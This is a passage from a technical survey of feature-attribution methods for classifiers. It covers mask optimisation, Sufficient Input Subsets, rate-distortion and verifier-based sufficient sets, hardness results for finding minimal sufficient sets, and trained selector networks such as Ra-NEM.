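Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi used a penalty to enforce the mask's area during gradient descent. The penalty is the squared distance between the mask's values, sorted in increasing order, and a target list with a zero for every pixel to remove followed by a one for every pixel to keep.

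Suppose an image has four pixels and the target area is half, so the target list is (0, 0, 1, 1). A mask of (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9) after sorting, and its squared distance from the target is 0.10. A mask with 0.5 everywhere has the same total area, but its squared distance is 1.0. The sorted comparison therefore enforces the area and also favours masks that clearly keep or remove each pixel. Because the values are sorted first, the optimisation can still choose which pixels to keep.

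This does bring back a weight, but it now multiplies the mask's deviation from the target instead of the mask's size, so a mask that meets the target exactly has a penalty of zero. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi could therefore make the weight as large as their numerical methods allowed. They started it at 300 and doubled it twice over 1,600 iterations.

To find the smallest region that preserves the classifier's response, they solved the fixed-area problem repeatedly and took

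a* = the smallest area a at which the best mask's score is at least t

This turns a performance-floor problem into a series of fixed-size problems. They used areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and set t to the score on the full image, where the score was the network's raw output for the class before conversion to a probability. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image and blurring the rest gave a higher score than the full image. Plotting the best score against the area gives a feature-compression curve for one image.

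The paper calls the mask "extremal" because no smaller mask reaches the floor. That is true if the optimiser finds the best mask at every area, but gradient descent may miss it, and only an exact search could prove that no smaller mask works. The sweep is also coarse. If a* is 20%, the optimiser succeeded at 20% and failed at 10%, so the true minimum could be anywhere in between, or lower still if gradient descent missed a smaller mask that works.

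Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi also found that a larger area always gave at least as high a score for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. Their masks had to fill the whole area, so a larger mask might have been forced to include pixels that counted against the class. The result suggests that this rarely lowered the score. With only an upper limit on area, the best possible score could never have fallen as the limit grew, because the smaller mask would still have been allowed.

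However, the test covered only areas below a*, so it does not show that scores keep rising once the mask has reached the floor. If it used the six areas listed above, it was also easy for many images to pass. For example, an image that reaches the floor at 10% has only one smaller area, 5%, so there is no second score to compare it with.

Several later methods follow the same approach. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) keeps the sorted-mask term and the search for the smallest sufficient area, but uses a small network to produce the mask for any area the user requests. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), one parameter controls how much of the image can stay visible, and the mask can preserve a vision model's internal representation of the image instead of its class probabilities. *Extremal Contours* (2025) offers both a target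 area and a weight that adjusts automatically to find a compact region. As in the earlier work, smaller target areas preserved less of the network's response.

*Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) instead sets a limit on the approximation error and searches for the smallest set of features that preserves the prediction within that limit. But it selects features by their scores in an existing saliency map, so it may miss a smaller set that doesn't follow the map's ranking.

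### Staying within a size limit with Frank-Wolfe

In *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021) minimised distortion subject to a limit on the mask's size, |m| ≤ k, so they needed no penalty weight. Distortion, their measure of performance, is the average squared change in the classifier's output when random noise replaces the removed features.

They chose a size limit over a performance floor because it is easier to optimise. The average of two masks that satisfy a size limit also satisfies it, so the allowed masks form a convex set. The average of two masks that meet a performance floor may fall below it. In the ear example, either ear alone gives a score of 0.7. If the formula also applies to fractional values, the average of the two one-ear masks keeps half of each ear and scores 0.1 + 0.6·0.5 = 0.4. Both one-ear masks therefore meet a floor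 of 0.65, but their average does not.

The Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which dates from 1956, takes advantage of convexity. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Calculate how fast the distortion would change if each mask value rose slightly.
2. Build a target mask with a 1 for the k features that would reduce the distortion fastest and a 0 for all others. (If fewer than k features would reduce it, only those get a 1.)
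3. Move the current mask part of the way towards the target mask.

The new mask is a weighted average of two masks within the size limit, so it is within the limit too. The steps get smaller as the algorithm proceeds. Because the distortion is not convex, the algorithm may converge to a good mask rather than the best one.

Macdonald and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, and on STL-10, which contains colour photographs that they enlarged to 150,528 input values each. On MNIST, each mask had low distortion at the size it was optimised for but more distortion than necessary at other sizes. A single ranking had the same problem in the film review example. The masks still had much in common, since the larger ones mostly added pixels to the smaller ones.

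Averaging the masks from several sizes gave a ranking that did well across the whole range of sizes. On STL-10 it beat the older penalty version of the same method at every size. Macdonald and colleagues also optimised a ranking for all sizes at once, which gave the best results on MNIST but needed too much computation for STL-10. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimises masks at several sizes together and requires each mask to be contained in the next larger one. It reports that this works better than penalising each mask's deviation from a target area.

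This size limit has a weakness because it restricts the sum of the mask values, not the number of features. Applying the formula for the two-feature classifier in the penalty example again to fractional values gives a score of 0.5 for a mask that keeps half of each feature, which has a total size of 1. The best mask that keeps one whole feature has the same size but scores only 0.3. The fractional mask looks better, but it does not identify a feature to remove. Rounding it up keeps both features, and dropping one lowers the score to 0.3. One should therefore convert an optimised mask to zeros and ones and run the classifier again before claiming that the selected features meet a floor.

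### Probabilistic Linear Explanations

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, combine a strict limit on the number of features with importance scores like those of a saliency map. They explain a prediction with a linear function, as LIME does, but the function may have at most k non-zero weights and must exactly match the classifier's output on the input it explains. They call the second constraint anchoring.

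In one of their examples, a bank's model sets an applicant's interest rate at 8%. With k = 2, the explanation attributes −3 percentage points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history. These add up to 8, as anchoring requires. A set of the same two features, without these values, would not show that they push the rate in opposite directions.

LIME has no such requirement. Its equal-weight fit to the ear classifier, which was off by 0.15 on every mask, predicts 1.15 for the full input instead of 1.0. Forcing the linear model to return 1.0 for the full input raises its mean squared error over the eight masks from 0.0225 to 0.0281. An anchored explanation can therefore have a higher average error solely because of this extra condition.

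Koriche, Lagniez and Tran measured two kinds of error on random inputs similar to the original. Fidelity error is the average squared difference between the classifier and the linear function used as the explanation, divided by four. Relevance error is measured only on the inputs to which the linear function gives the same value as it gives the original. For a two-class problem, it is the share of those inputs that the classifier puts in a different class from the original.

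Minimising relevance error directly is computationally hard, so Koriche and colleagues minimised fidelity error under the two constraints. They proved that an anchored explanation's relevance error is at most (1 + e^−σ)^k times its fidelity error, where a larger σ means the random inputs stay closer to the original. With five features and σ = 1, the multiplier is 4.79. They used an exact solver with a two-minute limit and a faster approximate solver that alternates between taking gradient steps and moving to the nearest function that satisfies both constraints.

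Koriche and colleagues compared these with LIME on 16 tabular datasets, eight for classification and eight for predicting a number. After conversion to yes-or-no features, the datasets had between 12 and 1,652 features. The researchers trained a neural network on each dataset and explained its output for ten inputs, 160 in total. Each explanation could use at most five features.

LIME always stayed within the limit of five features, but it violated anchoring in all 160 cases. In seven of the 80 classification cases, its linear model was off by more than 1 at the input it was explaining. Since the two classes were −1 and +1, this put the model's output on the wrong side of zero.

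Despite this, LIME had a lower fidelity error than the exact solver on many of the datasets. On COMPAS, a criminal justice dataset, its error was 0.094, compared with 0.104 for the exact solver. When the exact solver finishes, no function that satisfies all the constraints can have a lower error, so LIME can have a lower error only by breaking a constraint. The only one it broke was anchoring, and its advantage was strongly correlated with how far it missed the classifier's output (r = 0.92).

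Relevance error gave the opposite ranking. LIME did worse than the exact solver on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the other, with a median error 1.3 times as high. On Credit Approval, LIME's error was 0.043 and the exact solver's was 0.007. Each average covers only ten inputs, and the results varied widely between them, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain, but their direction was consistent. In a further test on four datasets, the constrained methods had lower relevance error with 100 random samples than LIME had with 100,000.

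These constraints still do not set a performance floor. On the Nomao classification dataset, the exact solver's average relevance error was 0.225, so on average, more than a fifth of the inputs that its explanations treated as equivalent to the original got the opposite class. A user who wanted that share below 5% would have to make that limit the constraint and allow as many features as needed to meet it.

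## Finding the smallest sufficient set for one input

For a single input, retained accuracy and agreement can only be 0% or 100%, so it is more informative to set the floor on the retained score. The floor has to be higher than the score of the fully masked input, or the empty set will meet it. In the loan example, the average applicant gets a confidence of 0.5, so a floor of 0.5 requires no features. The original score of 0.85 is a natural upper limit for the floor, although removing features that count against the class makes some classifiers more confident.

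A sensible choice between these limits is the score at which the decision changes. If a lender approves applicants at 0.75, a floor of 0.75 means the kept features are enough for approval. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) recommended a decision threshold of this kind and used 0.85 for a model that rated the aroma of beers from written reviews. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) used 0.99 for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small labelled photographs, and 0.9 for ImageNet.

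### Four meanings of "sufficient"

Whether a set meets the floor also depends on what replaces the missing features. Suppose the lender keeps the applicant's income and debt but removes the years in the current job. Of all applicants, 10% have just started their job, 80% have had it for five years and 10% for ten years. Filling in these three values gives a classifier confidence of 0.48, 0.80 and 0.95, respectively.

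Write f(S, r) for the confidence when the features in S keep their values and r replaces the others. With a floor of 0.75, income and debt are sufficient under three of the four common definitions:

| Replacement | Requirement | Income and debt only |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed value (the average) | f(S, r) ≥ 0.75 | 0.80, sufficient |
| Random values, on average | mean of f(S, r) ≥ 0.75 | 0.78, sufficient |
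| Random values, with high probability | f(S, r) ≥ 0.75 for at least 90% of r | 90%, sufficient |
| Every possible value | f(S, r) ≥ 0.75 for all r | 0.48 at worst, not sufficient |

Testing a fixed replacement takes only one classifier call, but the result holds only for that replacement. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) consider a fixed replacement reasonable when it has an established meaning, as with the special token that many language models learn to treat as a missing word.

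The two definitions that use random values can disagree. If half the replacements give a score of 1.0 and the other half give 0.6, the average is 0.8, but the score meets a floor of 0.75 only half the time. Both definitions also depend on the distribution of replacements. A lender with many newly hired applicants would get a lower average and a lower probability from the same classifier.

Requiring the floor to hold for every replacement gives the strongest guarantee, which matters most in safety-critical systems, but it can make the set useless as an explanation. A large enough debt, a low enough income or a new job would each lower the confidence for this applicant below 0.75, so only the complete row is sufficient. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, notes that such sets are usually too big in practice, which is why researchers introduced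 the high-probability version. Another solution is to allow only replacements close to the original value. If the job column can change by at most two years, the confidence stays above 0.75, and income and debt are sufficient again.

### The Sufficient Input Subsets algorithm

Carter, Mueller and colleagues designed Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS) for the first definition, with each feature's average over the dataset as its replacement. It needs no access to the classifier's internals. The algorithm removes all the features one by one and then restores some of them:

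1. Start with all p features.
2. For each remaining feature, run the classifier with that feature removed as well.
3. Permanently remove the feature whose loss leaves the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no features remain.
5. Restore features in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the score reaches the floor. The restored features are the sufficient set.
6. Remove this set from the input and search the remaining features for another one. Stop when the remaining features together no longer meet the floor.

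This example uses the classifier with whiskers and two interchangeable ears, and a floor of 0.65. Removing either ear leaves a score of 1.0, while removing the whiskers leaves 0.7, so the algorithm first removes an ear, say the left one. It then removes the whiskers, which leaves 0.7, because removing the right ear instead would leave 0.4. It removes the right ear last. Restoring the right ear brings the score back to 0.7, which is above the floor, so the first sufficient set is the right ear alone. A second search finds the left ear. The whiskers alone score only 0.4, so the algorithm stops.

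The second search partly answers the objection that a selection shows only one member of a redundant group, but it cannot find a set that overlaps the first. At a floor of 0.75, the algorithm returns the right ear with the whiskers and then stops, because the left ear alone scores only 0.7. The left ear with the whiskers would also be sufficient, but the first set already uses the whiskers.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues continue removing features after the score falls below the floor, because removing more can raise it again. They choose a set only once the removal is complete.

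The first search requires p + (p − 1) + … + 1 = p(p + 1)/2 classifier calls to test the removals. That is six calls for three features, 524,800 for the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, and about 1.26 billion for a 224-by-224-pixel image. A graphics processor can run all the tests in a round at once, which saves time but does not reduce the number of calls.

Carter, Jain and colleagues therefore developed Batched Gradient SIS for larger images. It uses a single gradient to estimate how much the score would change if each pixel's mask value changed slightly, instead of testing every remaining pixel separately. It then removes the k pixels that appear least important and calculates a new gradient. For an image with p pixels, each search takes about p/k gradient evaluations, or roughly 500 for a 224-by-224-pixel image with k = 100. The resulting sets still keep the score at or above the floor,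 but they may be larger than those from the original algorithm because a gradient does not measure the effect of removing a whole pixel, or 100 pixels together.

Carter, Jain and colleagues used the original algorithm on CIFAR-10. The average sufficient set contained less than 5% of the image, usually in patterns that people could not recognise. For one network, many of the selected pixels lay along the bottom border because of how the algorithm broke ties. A set can therefore be sufficient even though the location of its features partly reflects an arbitrary choice in the search.

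### When nothing can be dropped but a smaller set exists

Even if no feature can be dropped from a sufficient set, a smaller sufficient set may exist. The film review model in the first section returns 0.9 for "very good", 0.7 for "nice" and 0.6 for "good" alone. At a floor of 0.7, "very" and "good" together are sufficient, and dropping either takes the score below the floor. But the single word "nice" is also sufficient.

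Removing "nice" from the full review leaves the score at 0.9, whereas removing "very" or "good" lowers it to 0.7, so SIS removes "nice" first. It then returns the larger set, "very" and "good", and finds "nice" only in its second search. Removing the least harmful feature at each step therefore doesn't always find the smallest set first.

A sufficient set is *subset-minimal* if no smaller set inside it is sufficient, and *cardinally minimal* if no sufficient set has fewer features. "Very" and "good" form a subset-minimal set, and "nice" is cardinally minimal. Carter, Mueller and colleagues wanted subset-minimal sets, but they proved only that SIS returns a set from which no *single* feature can be dropped without losing sufficiency. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) calls this weaker property *locally minimal*.

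The difference appears when features cancel each other. Suppose that a sentiment classifier gives these invented scores to parts of the phrase "great, not boring":

| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| great, not, boring | 0.9 |
| not, boring | 0.6 |
| great, boring | 0.5 |
| great, not | 0.3 |
| great | 0.8 |
| not | 0.2 |
| boring | 0.1 |

With a floor of 0.7, removing any single word drops the score below the floor, but removing both "not" and "boring" does not. SIS removes "great" first because "not boring" has the highest score of the two-word options, so it never tests "great" alone and returns all three words.

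This cannot happen if the classifier is monotone, meaning that keeping an additional feature never lowers the score. If a smaller set inside S is sufficient, it stays sufficient when all but one of the other features in S are added back, so that one feature could have been dropped from S on its own. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CIDR*, study the deletion version of the problem, which is to find the smallest set of words whose removal lowers the score to a threshold. They criticise an earlier greedy algorithm for assuming monotonicity, which ordinary neural networks lack, and for considering words in isolation. Their method scores pairs of words to detect interactions, then chooses among the pairs.

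Carter, Mueller and colleagues proved that backward selection finds the smallest set for any classifier that adds up a weighted value for each feature and passes the total through an increasing function, as the loan classifier does. The applicant's income adds 0.8 to the total relative to the average applicant's, debt adds 0.6 and the job adds 0.3. The algorithm keeps the largest contributions, so with a score floor of 0.8 it returns income and debt, which give a score of 0.802.

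### Rate-distortion explanations

With random replacements, one can limit how far the classifier's output moves from its original value. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, took this idea from data compression, where a shorter file usually means a less accurate copy. They treat the kept features as the compressed input and measure the error in the classifier's score. For a set S, the distortion is

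D(S) = average of ½·(f(x) − f(y))²

where x is the original input and y keeps the features in S but draws all the others at random. The smallest set under a distortion limit ε has size

R(ε) = min |S|, subject to D(S) ≤ ε

If the lender keeps income and debt, the distortion is about 0.008. This is the sum of ½·(f(x) − average score)² and half the variance of the scores, and about three quarters of it comes from the variance. The average score of 0.78 is not far from the original 0.85, but the score for a newly hired applicant is much lower. Unlike a performance floor, a distortion limit also penalises scores that are higher than the original, such as the 0.95 for an applicant with ten years in the job.

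If the classifier outputs only 0 or 1, the squared difference is 1 when the class changes and 0 otherwise. The distortion D(S) is then half the probability of a change, so preserving the class with probability at least δ is the same as keeping D(S) at or below (1 − δ)/2. For δ = 0.95, the limit is 0.025.

Searching all sets is impractical, so Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues let each feature have a mask value sᵢ between 0 and 1 and

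minimise D(s) + λ·Σ sᵢ

The later Frank-Wolfe method improved on this penalty version by imposing a size limit. The penalty version no longer contains ε, so its result may exceed the distortion limit.

Optimising the mask also requires repeatedly estimating the average distortion. Random sampling can be too slow for large inputs, so Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues pass a mean and a variance through the network instead of individual images. At each layer, they treat the incoming values as normally distributed and calculate the mean and variance of the output. The simplest version ignores correlations between neurons, so it minimises an approximation of the distortion.

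CartoonX applies the same optimisation to wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. A wavelet representation describes an image as a sum of patterns at different positions and scales, and needs only a few coefficients to describe a smooth area with a sharp edge. In *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) replaced the removed coefficients with random noise that had the same mean and spread as the coefficients at that scale. The kept coefficients produce a simplified image, whereas pixel masks tend to look like scattered dots.

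In the original paper's tests, CartoonX achieved lower distortion with fewer coefficients than the other methods. But changing one coefficient can affect many pixels, so using few coefficients does not mean the classifier needs only a small area of the image.

Kolek and colleagues chose to replace missing content with noise rather than realistic generated images. If a generator adds a car whenever a traffic light is visible, the mask may omit the car even though the classifier relies on it. Noise avoids this problem but produces images unlike those in the training data.

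### Proving sufficiency for every replacement

No number of random tests can prove that a set is sufficient for every replacement, because the next test might be the one that fails. A neural network verifier can prove it by showing mathematically that no input in a given region gets a different class. The usual search combines a verifier with greedy removal:

1. Start by fixing all features at their original values.
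2. Choose one fixed feature and ask the verifier whether the class would stay the same if this feature and those already released could take any value in the region.
3. If so, release the feature. Otherwise keep it fixed.
4. Continue until every feature has had one test.

The result is subset-minimal because fixing another feature can only reduce the number of replacements that could change the class. The search takes one verifier query per feature, but each query can be slow. The order of the tests also matters.

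Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, found a way to get the smallest set for one type of network. A neural additive model computes

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where each fᵢ is a small neural network that takes a single feature. Suppose the total is 6.5 above the decision boundary, and releasing each of four features could lower it by at most 1, 2, 3 and 5. Releasing the features with the smallest possible drops first allows three releases, for a total drop of 6, so only one feature has to stay fixed. If the search releases the feature with a possible drop of 5 first, it can release only one more, the one with a drop of 1. The two features that remain fixed are subset-minimal but not cardinally minimal.

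The algorithm needs only the order of the drops, so it avoids calculating each one exactly, which would take too much computation. It uses the verifier to narrow the possible range of each feature's drop until the ranges no longer overlap. Because each fᵢ has only one input, these queries are much easier than queries about the whole model, and they can run in parallel. A binary search through the ordered list then finds how many features to keep, using about log₂ n queries about the whole model for n features. For 32 features, that is about five queries instead of 32.

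The researchers compared the algorithm with greedy searches on three tabular datasets. One greedy search tested features in a fixed order and the other ordered them by how sensitive the output was to each feature. The table gives the average number of features kept and the average time:

| Dataset | New algorithm | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, sensitivity order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
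| CREDIT | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The new algorithm always finds the smallest set, but its practical benefit varied by dataset. On CREDIT, the sensitivity order produced sets that were almost as small. On FICO HELOC, the new algorithm took more than twice as long as the fixed-order search, even though the paper describes it as substantially faster overall.

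Bassan, Elboher and colleagues also replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took only five to seven seconds. The resulting sets were smaller, with 2.7 features on CREDIT and 3.0 on FICO HELOC, but the verifier confirmed only 31% and 25% of them as sufficient. The samples missed values that could change the class, so the search dropped too many features from the sets.

These guarantees have two restrictions. According to the paper, verifiers do not yet scale to the largest modern networks. The fast search also requires an additive model, which, like LIME's linear model, cannot reproduce the ear classifier's scores.

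### How hard it is to find the smallest set

For classifiers in general, finding the smallest sufficient set is a very hard computational problem. Computer scientists usually consider a problem manageable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems with such an algorithm. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would mean that P = NP. Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but no one has proved it.

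Σ₂ᵖ and NP^PP are larger classes. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could solve any NP problem in one step. For NP^PP, the computer can instead determine in one step whether more than half of a program's possible random choices lead to "yes".

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied sufficiency for every replacement. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, studied the high-probability definition. Both considered classifiers with yes-or-no features, and Bassan, Eliav and Gur extended the results to neural networks with any discrete or continuous features. The question in each case is whether a sufficient set with at most k features exists:

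| Classifier | Definition of sufficiency | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (a weighted sum with a cutoff) | Every replacement | Polynomial time | Barceló and colleagues |
| Decision tree | Every replacement | NP-complete | Barceló and colleagues |
| Neural network | Every replacement | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Barceló and colleagues |
| Logical circuit | Probability at least δ, for ½ ≤ δ < 1 | NP^PP-complete | Wäldchen and colleagues |
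| Neural network | One fixed replacement | NP-complete | Bassan, Eliav and Gur |
| Neural network | High probability | NP^PP-hard | Bassan, Eliav and Gur |

The classifications themselves require no unproven assumption. The conclusion that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the hard cases does require P ≠ NP.

Even checking whether a single set is sufficient can be hard. Barceló and colleagues proved that the check is coNP-complete for neural networks when the classification must stay the same under every possible replacement of the other features, so it also has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Wäldchen and colleagues showed that random sampling makes the check easy under the high-probability definition if borderline cases do not matter. They use 2·ln(3)/γ² random replacements, rounded up, to distinguish a probability of at least δ from one below δ − γ. With γ = 0.05, it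 takes 879 classifier calls to answer correctly with probability at least two thirds, and more samples make the answer more reliable.

Even with sampling, choosing which set to check remains hard. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, for any α between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest set to within a factor of d^(1−α), where d is the number of features, unless P = NP. The result holds for every δ strictly between 0 and 1, even with a gap γ smaller than δ. For 10,000 features and α = 0.1, the factor is about 4,000. Keeping all the features guarantees a factor of d, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee much better.

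The proof builds a classifier from a logical formula. The classifier outputs 1 if one group of features satisfies the formula or if every feature in a second, much longer group equals 1. The input to explain is all ones. If the formula can be satisfied, a small part of the first group is enough to preserve the output with high probability. If it can't, the set must contain nearly all of the second group. An algorithm that approximates the size of the smallest set reasonably well could therefore decide whether the formula can be satisfied, which is the NP-complete problem SAT.

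Bassan, Eliav and Gur proved similar limits for neural networks with n input features. For every ε > 0, approximating the smallest set to within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard if sufficiency is defined by a fixed replacement or by high probability. If the set must be sufficient under every possible replacement, approximating the smallest one to within a factor of n^(½−ε) is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. They therefore trained networks to output a sufficient set along with each prediction.

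Decision trees do not avoid the difficulty. Kozachinskiy's theorem says that, for every ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish between the following cases:

- Some set of at most n^ε features preserves the class with probability at least 1 − ε.
- No set of fewer than n − n^ε features preserves it with probability even ε.

With 10,000 features and ε = 0.25, the first case allows a set of ten features and the second requires at least 9,990. The theorem assumes that no algorithm solves SAT in quasi-polynomial time, where the exponent may grow like a power of log n. This is stronger than assuming P ≠ NP. Kozachinskiy needed it because SAT is easy for decision trees, and the alternative proof builds a tree of quasi-polynomial size.

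Finding a subset-minimal set can also be hard. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that, under the high-probability definition, no polynomial-time algorithm finds such sets for decision trees unless P = NP. But *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* gives polynomial-time algorithms for finding locally minimal sets in decision trees and several other types of classifier. A set is locally minimal if no single feature can be removed without making it insufficient. SIS also finds such sets for a fixed replacement.

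None of these theorems depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a deterministic algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables n. Lower bounds on running time that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported. The refutation does not contradict Kozachinskiy's assumption, because a running time such as 2^√n would refute the hypothesis without being quasi-polynomial. It also leaves P ≠ NP open.

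The refutation does not make the search faster in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

These hardness results concern the worst case, so a particular classifier and input may be much easier. When a sufficient set is small, one can sometimes prove that it is the smallest by testing every smaller set. If a search on 30 table columns finds a sufficient set of four, testing every set of three or fewer takes only 4,526 classifier calls with a fixed replacement. For a CIFAR-10 image and a sufficient set of 51 pixels, about 5% of the image, there are more than 10^80 smaller sets. SIS can show that those 51 pixels are sufficient and that no single pixel can be dropped, but not that 51 is the minimum.

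## Training a network to select the features

A search for a small sufficient set has to start again for every input. SIS took an average of 262 seconds per ImageNet photograph when Bassan, Eliav and Gur ran it. With a selector network, most of the computation happens in advance, during training. This second network learns from thousands of examples to output a mask or a ranking for any input in one pass. The one they trained took about a ten-thousandth of a second per photograph.

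SIS checks each set of features on the classifier before returning it. A selector only predicts which features will be enough, and it can be wrong about a new input, so anyone who needs a minimum level of performance still has to run the classifier on the masked input.

The classifier can stay frozen while the selector trains, or the two can train together. Training them together lets the classifier adapt to masked inputs, but it also lets the selector's choice of features encode the class.

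### Early selectors

Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained a selector for a frozen image classifier. It receives an image and the name of a class, and outputs a mask for that class. Its training minimises

λ₁·TV(m) + λ₂·(average of m) − log S(m) + λ₃·S(1 − m)^λ₄

where S(m) is the retained score and S(1 − m) is the score when the classifier sees only what the mask removes. The first two terms keep the mask smooth and small. The third rewards preserving the class, and the fourth penalises leaving evidence for it outside the mask, so the loss combines the preservation and deletion games. All four terms are penalties, and none of them sets a floor.

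At first the selector marked the dominant object whatever class name it was given. Dabkowski and Gal corrected this by giving it a wrong class name 30% of the time and applying only the size penalty in those cases, so that an empty mask gave the lowest loss. They also switched at random between a blurred image and a noisy random colour as the replacement, to stop the selector from exploiting either one.

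After training on 250,000 photographs, the selector could process more than 100 images per second. Boxes drawn around its masks failed to match the labelled object in 36.9% of cases, compared with 43.1% for the masks that Fong and Vedaldi optimised separately for each image. These error rates are only indirect evidence about the classifier, because a mask scores well for covering the whole object even if the classifier uses only part of it.

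*Learning to Explain* (2018) introduced L2X, which trains a selector network to choose a fixed number of features, k. The aim is to choose the features with the highest mutual information with the classifier's output, meaning those that most reduce the uncertainty about it. Mutual information is too hard to calculate directly, so L2X trains a stand-in network to predict the classifier's output from the selected features alone. Covert and colleagues point out that L2X trains the stand-in and the selector jointly. L2X uses the stand-in, not the original classifier, to evaluate the selections, and the original classifier stays fixed.

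### Ra-NEM and the area under the insertion curve

Ra-NEM, which Møller and colleagues introduced in 2026, ranks all the pixels instead of selecting a single set. Its selector takes the internal representations of a frozen classifier as input and scores each pixel. The selector is trained to maximise the area under the insertion curve, which plots the retained score as pixels are restored in ranked order.

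The area is an average over all d sizes, and an average over all sizes is also the expected result at a size chosen at random:

insertion area = (1/d) · Σ S(top i features) = expected value of S(top k features)

where k is equally likely to be any number from 1 to d. In the film review example, the ranking "good, very, nice" retains 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. Picking one of the three sizes at random gives 0.8 on average, which is the insertion area. Training can therefore pick a random k, keep the top k pixels, run the classifier once and adjust the selector to raise the score.

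This saves a lot of computation, since a 224-by-224-pixel image has 50,176 possible sizes. An error bound in the paper implies that about 740 random sizes are enough to estimate one image's area to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Ra-NEM uses only six per image, so each estimate is noisy, but the errors are as likely to push the selector one way as the other and largely cancel over many training steps.

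As the film review showed, a single ranking of features can give the best set at every size only if each of those sets contains the smaller ones. Møller and colleagues accept that this condition is unrealistic for many classifiers, and for those Ra-NEM's ranking is a compromise between the best sets of different sizes.

They also argue that maximising the insertion area optimises the deletion area too, but their equations define deletion as removing the *least* important features first. When the most important features are removed first, as is usual, the two goals can conflict, as in the film review.

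### The Gumbel top-k trick

Keeping the top k pixels creates a difficulty for gradient descent. A tiny change in a pixel's score usually leaves the same pixels in the top k, so the classifier's output does not change and the gradient is zero. Ra-NEM gets around this as follows:

1. Add a random number to each pixel's score. The number is −log(−log u), where u is a fresh random value between 0 and 1. This gives it a Gumbel distribution.
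2. Sort the sums and keep the k pixels with the largest ones.
3. Run the classifier on the resulting mask of zeros and ones.
4. When calculating the gradient, pretend that the mask was a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1 around the k-th largest sum.

The first two steps are the Gumbel top-k trick. They have the same effect as drawing k pixels one at a time without replacement, where each pixel's chance is proportional to the exponential of its score. Suppose three pixels have scores that give them chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on the first draw. With k = 2, the trick keeps the first and second pixels 71% of the time, the first and third 22% of the time, and the second and third 8% of the time. The selector therefore sometimes tries lower-scoring selections and can learn from the results.

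L2X also uses Gumbel noise, but it draws one feature at a time and repeats the draw k times. This is practical for the 4 to 10 features in its original tests but not for thousands of pixels. Ra-NEM needs only one sort for any k. The classifier also never receives a partly kept pixel during training, which avoids the problem with fractional masks in mask optimisation.

### How well Ra-NEM works

Møller and colleagues trained a selector for each of four ImageNet classifiers, using 10,000 unlabelled photographs, and tested it on 1,000 others. The table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better:

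| Classifier | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.607 | 0.568 | 0.397 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.332 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 | 0.313 |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.336 | 0.456 |

Ra-NEM had the highest score of all the tested methods on three classifiers but came fifth on VGG16. Its leads over RISE on ResNet-50 and over integrated gradients on ViT were narrow and did not reach the paper's significance level of p < 0.001, though its leads over the other methods on those two classifiers did. Five more training runs for ResNet-50 scored between 0.581 and 0.602, all above RISE. Using one random size per image instead of six lowered the ResNet-50 score to 0.520, below RISE.

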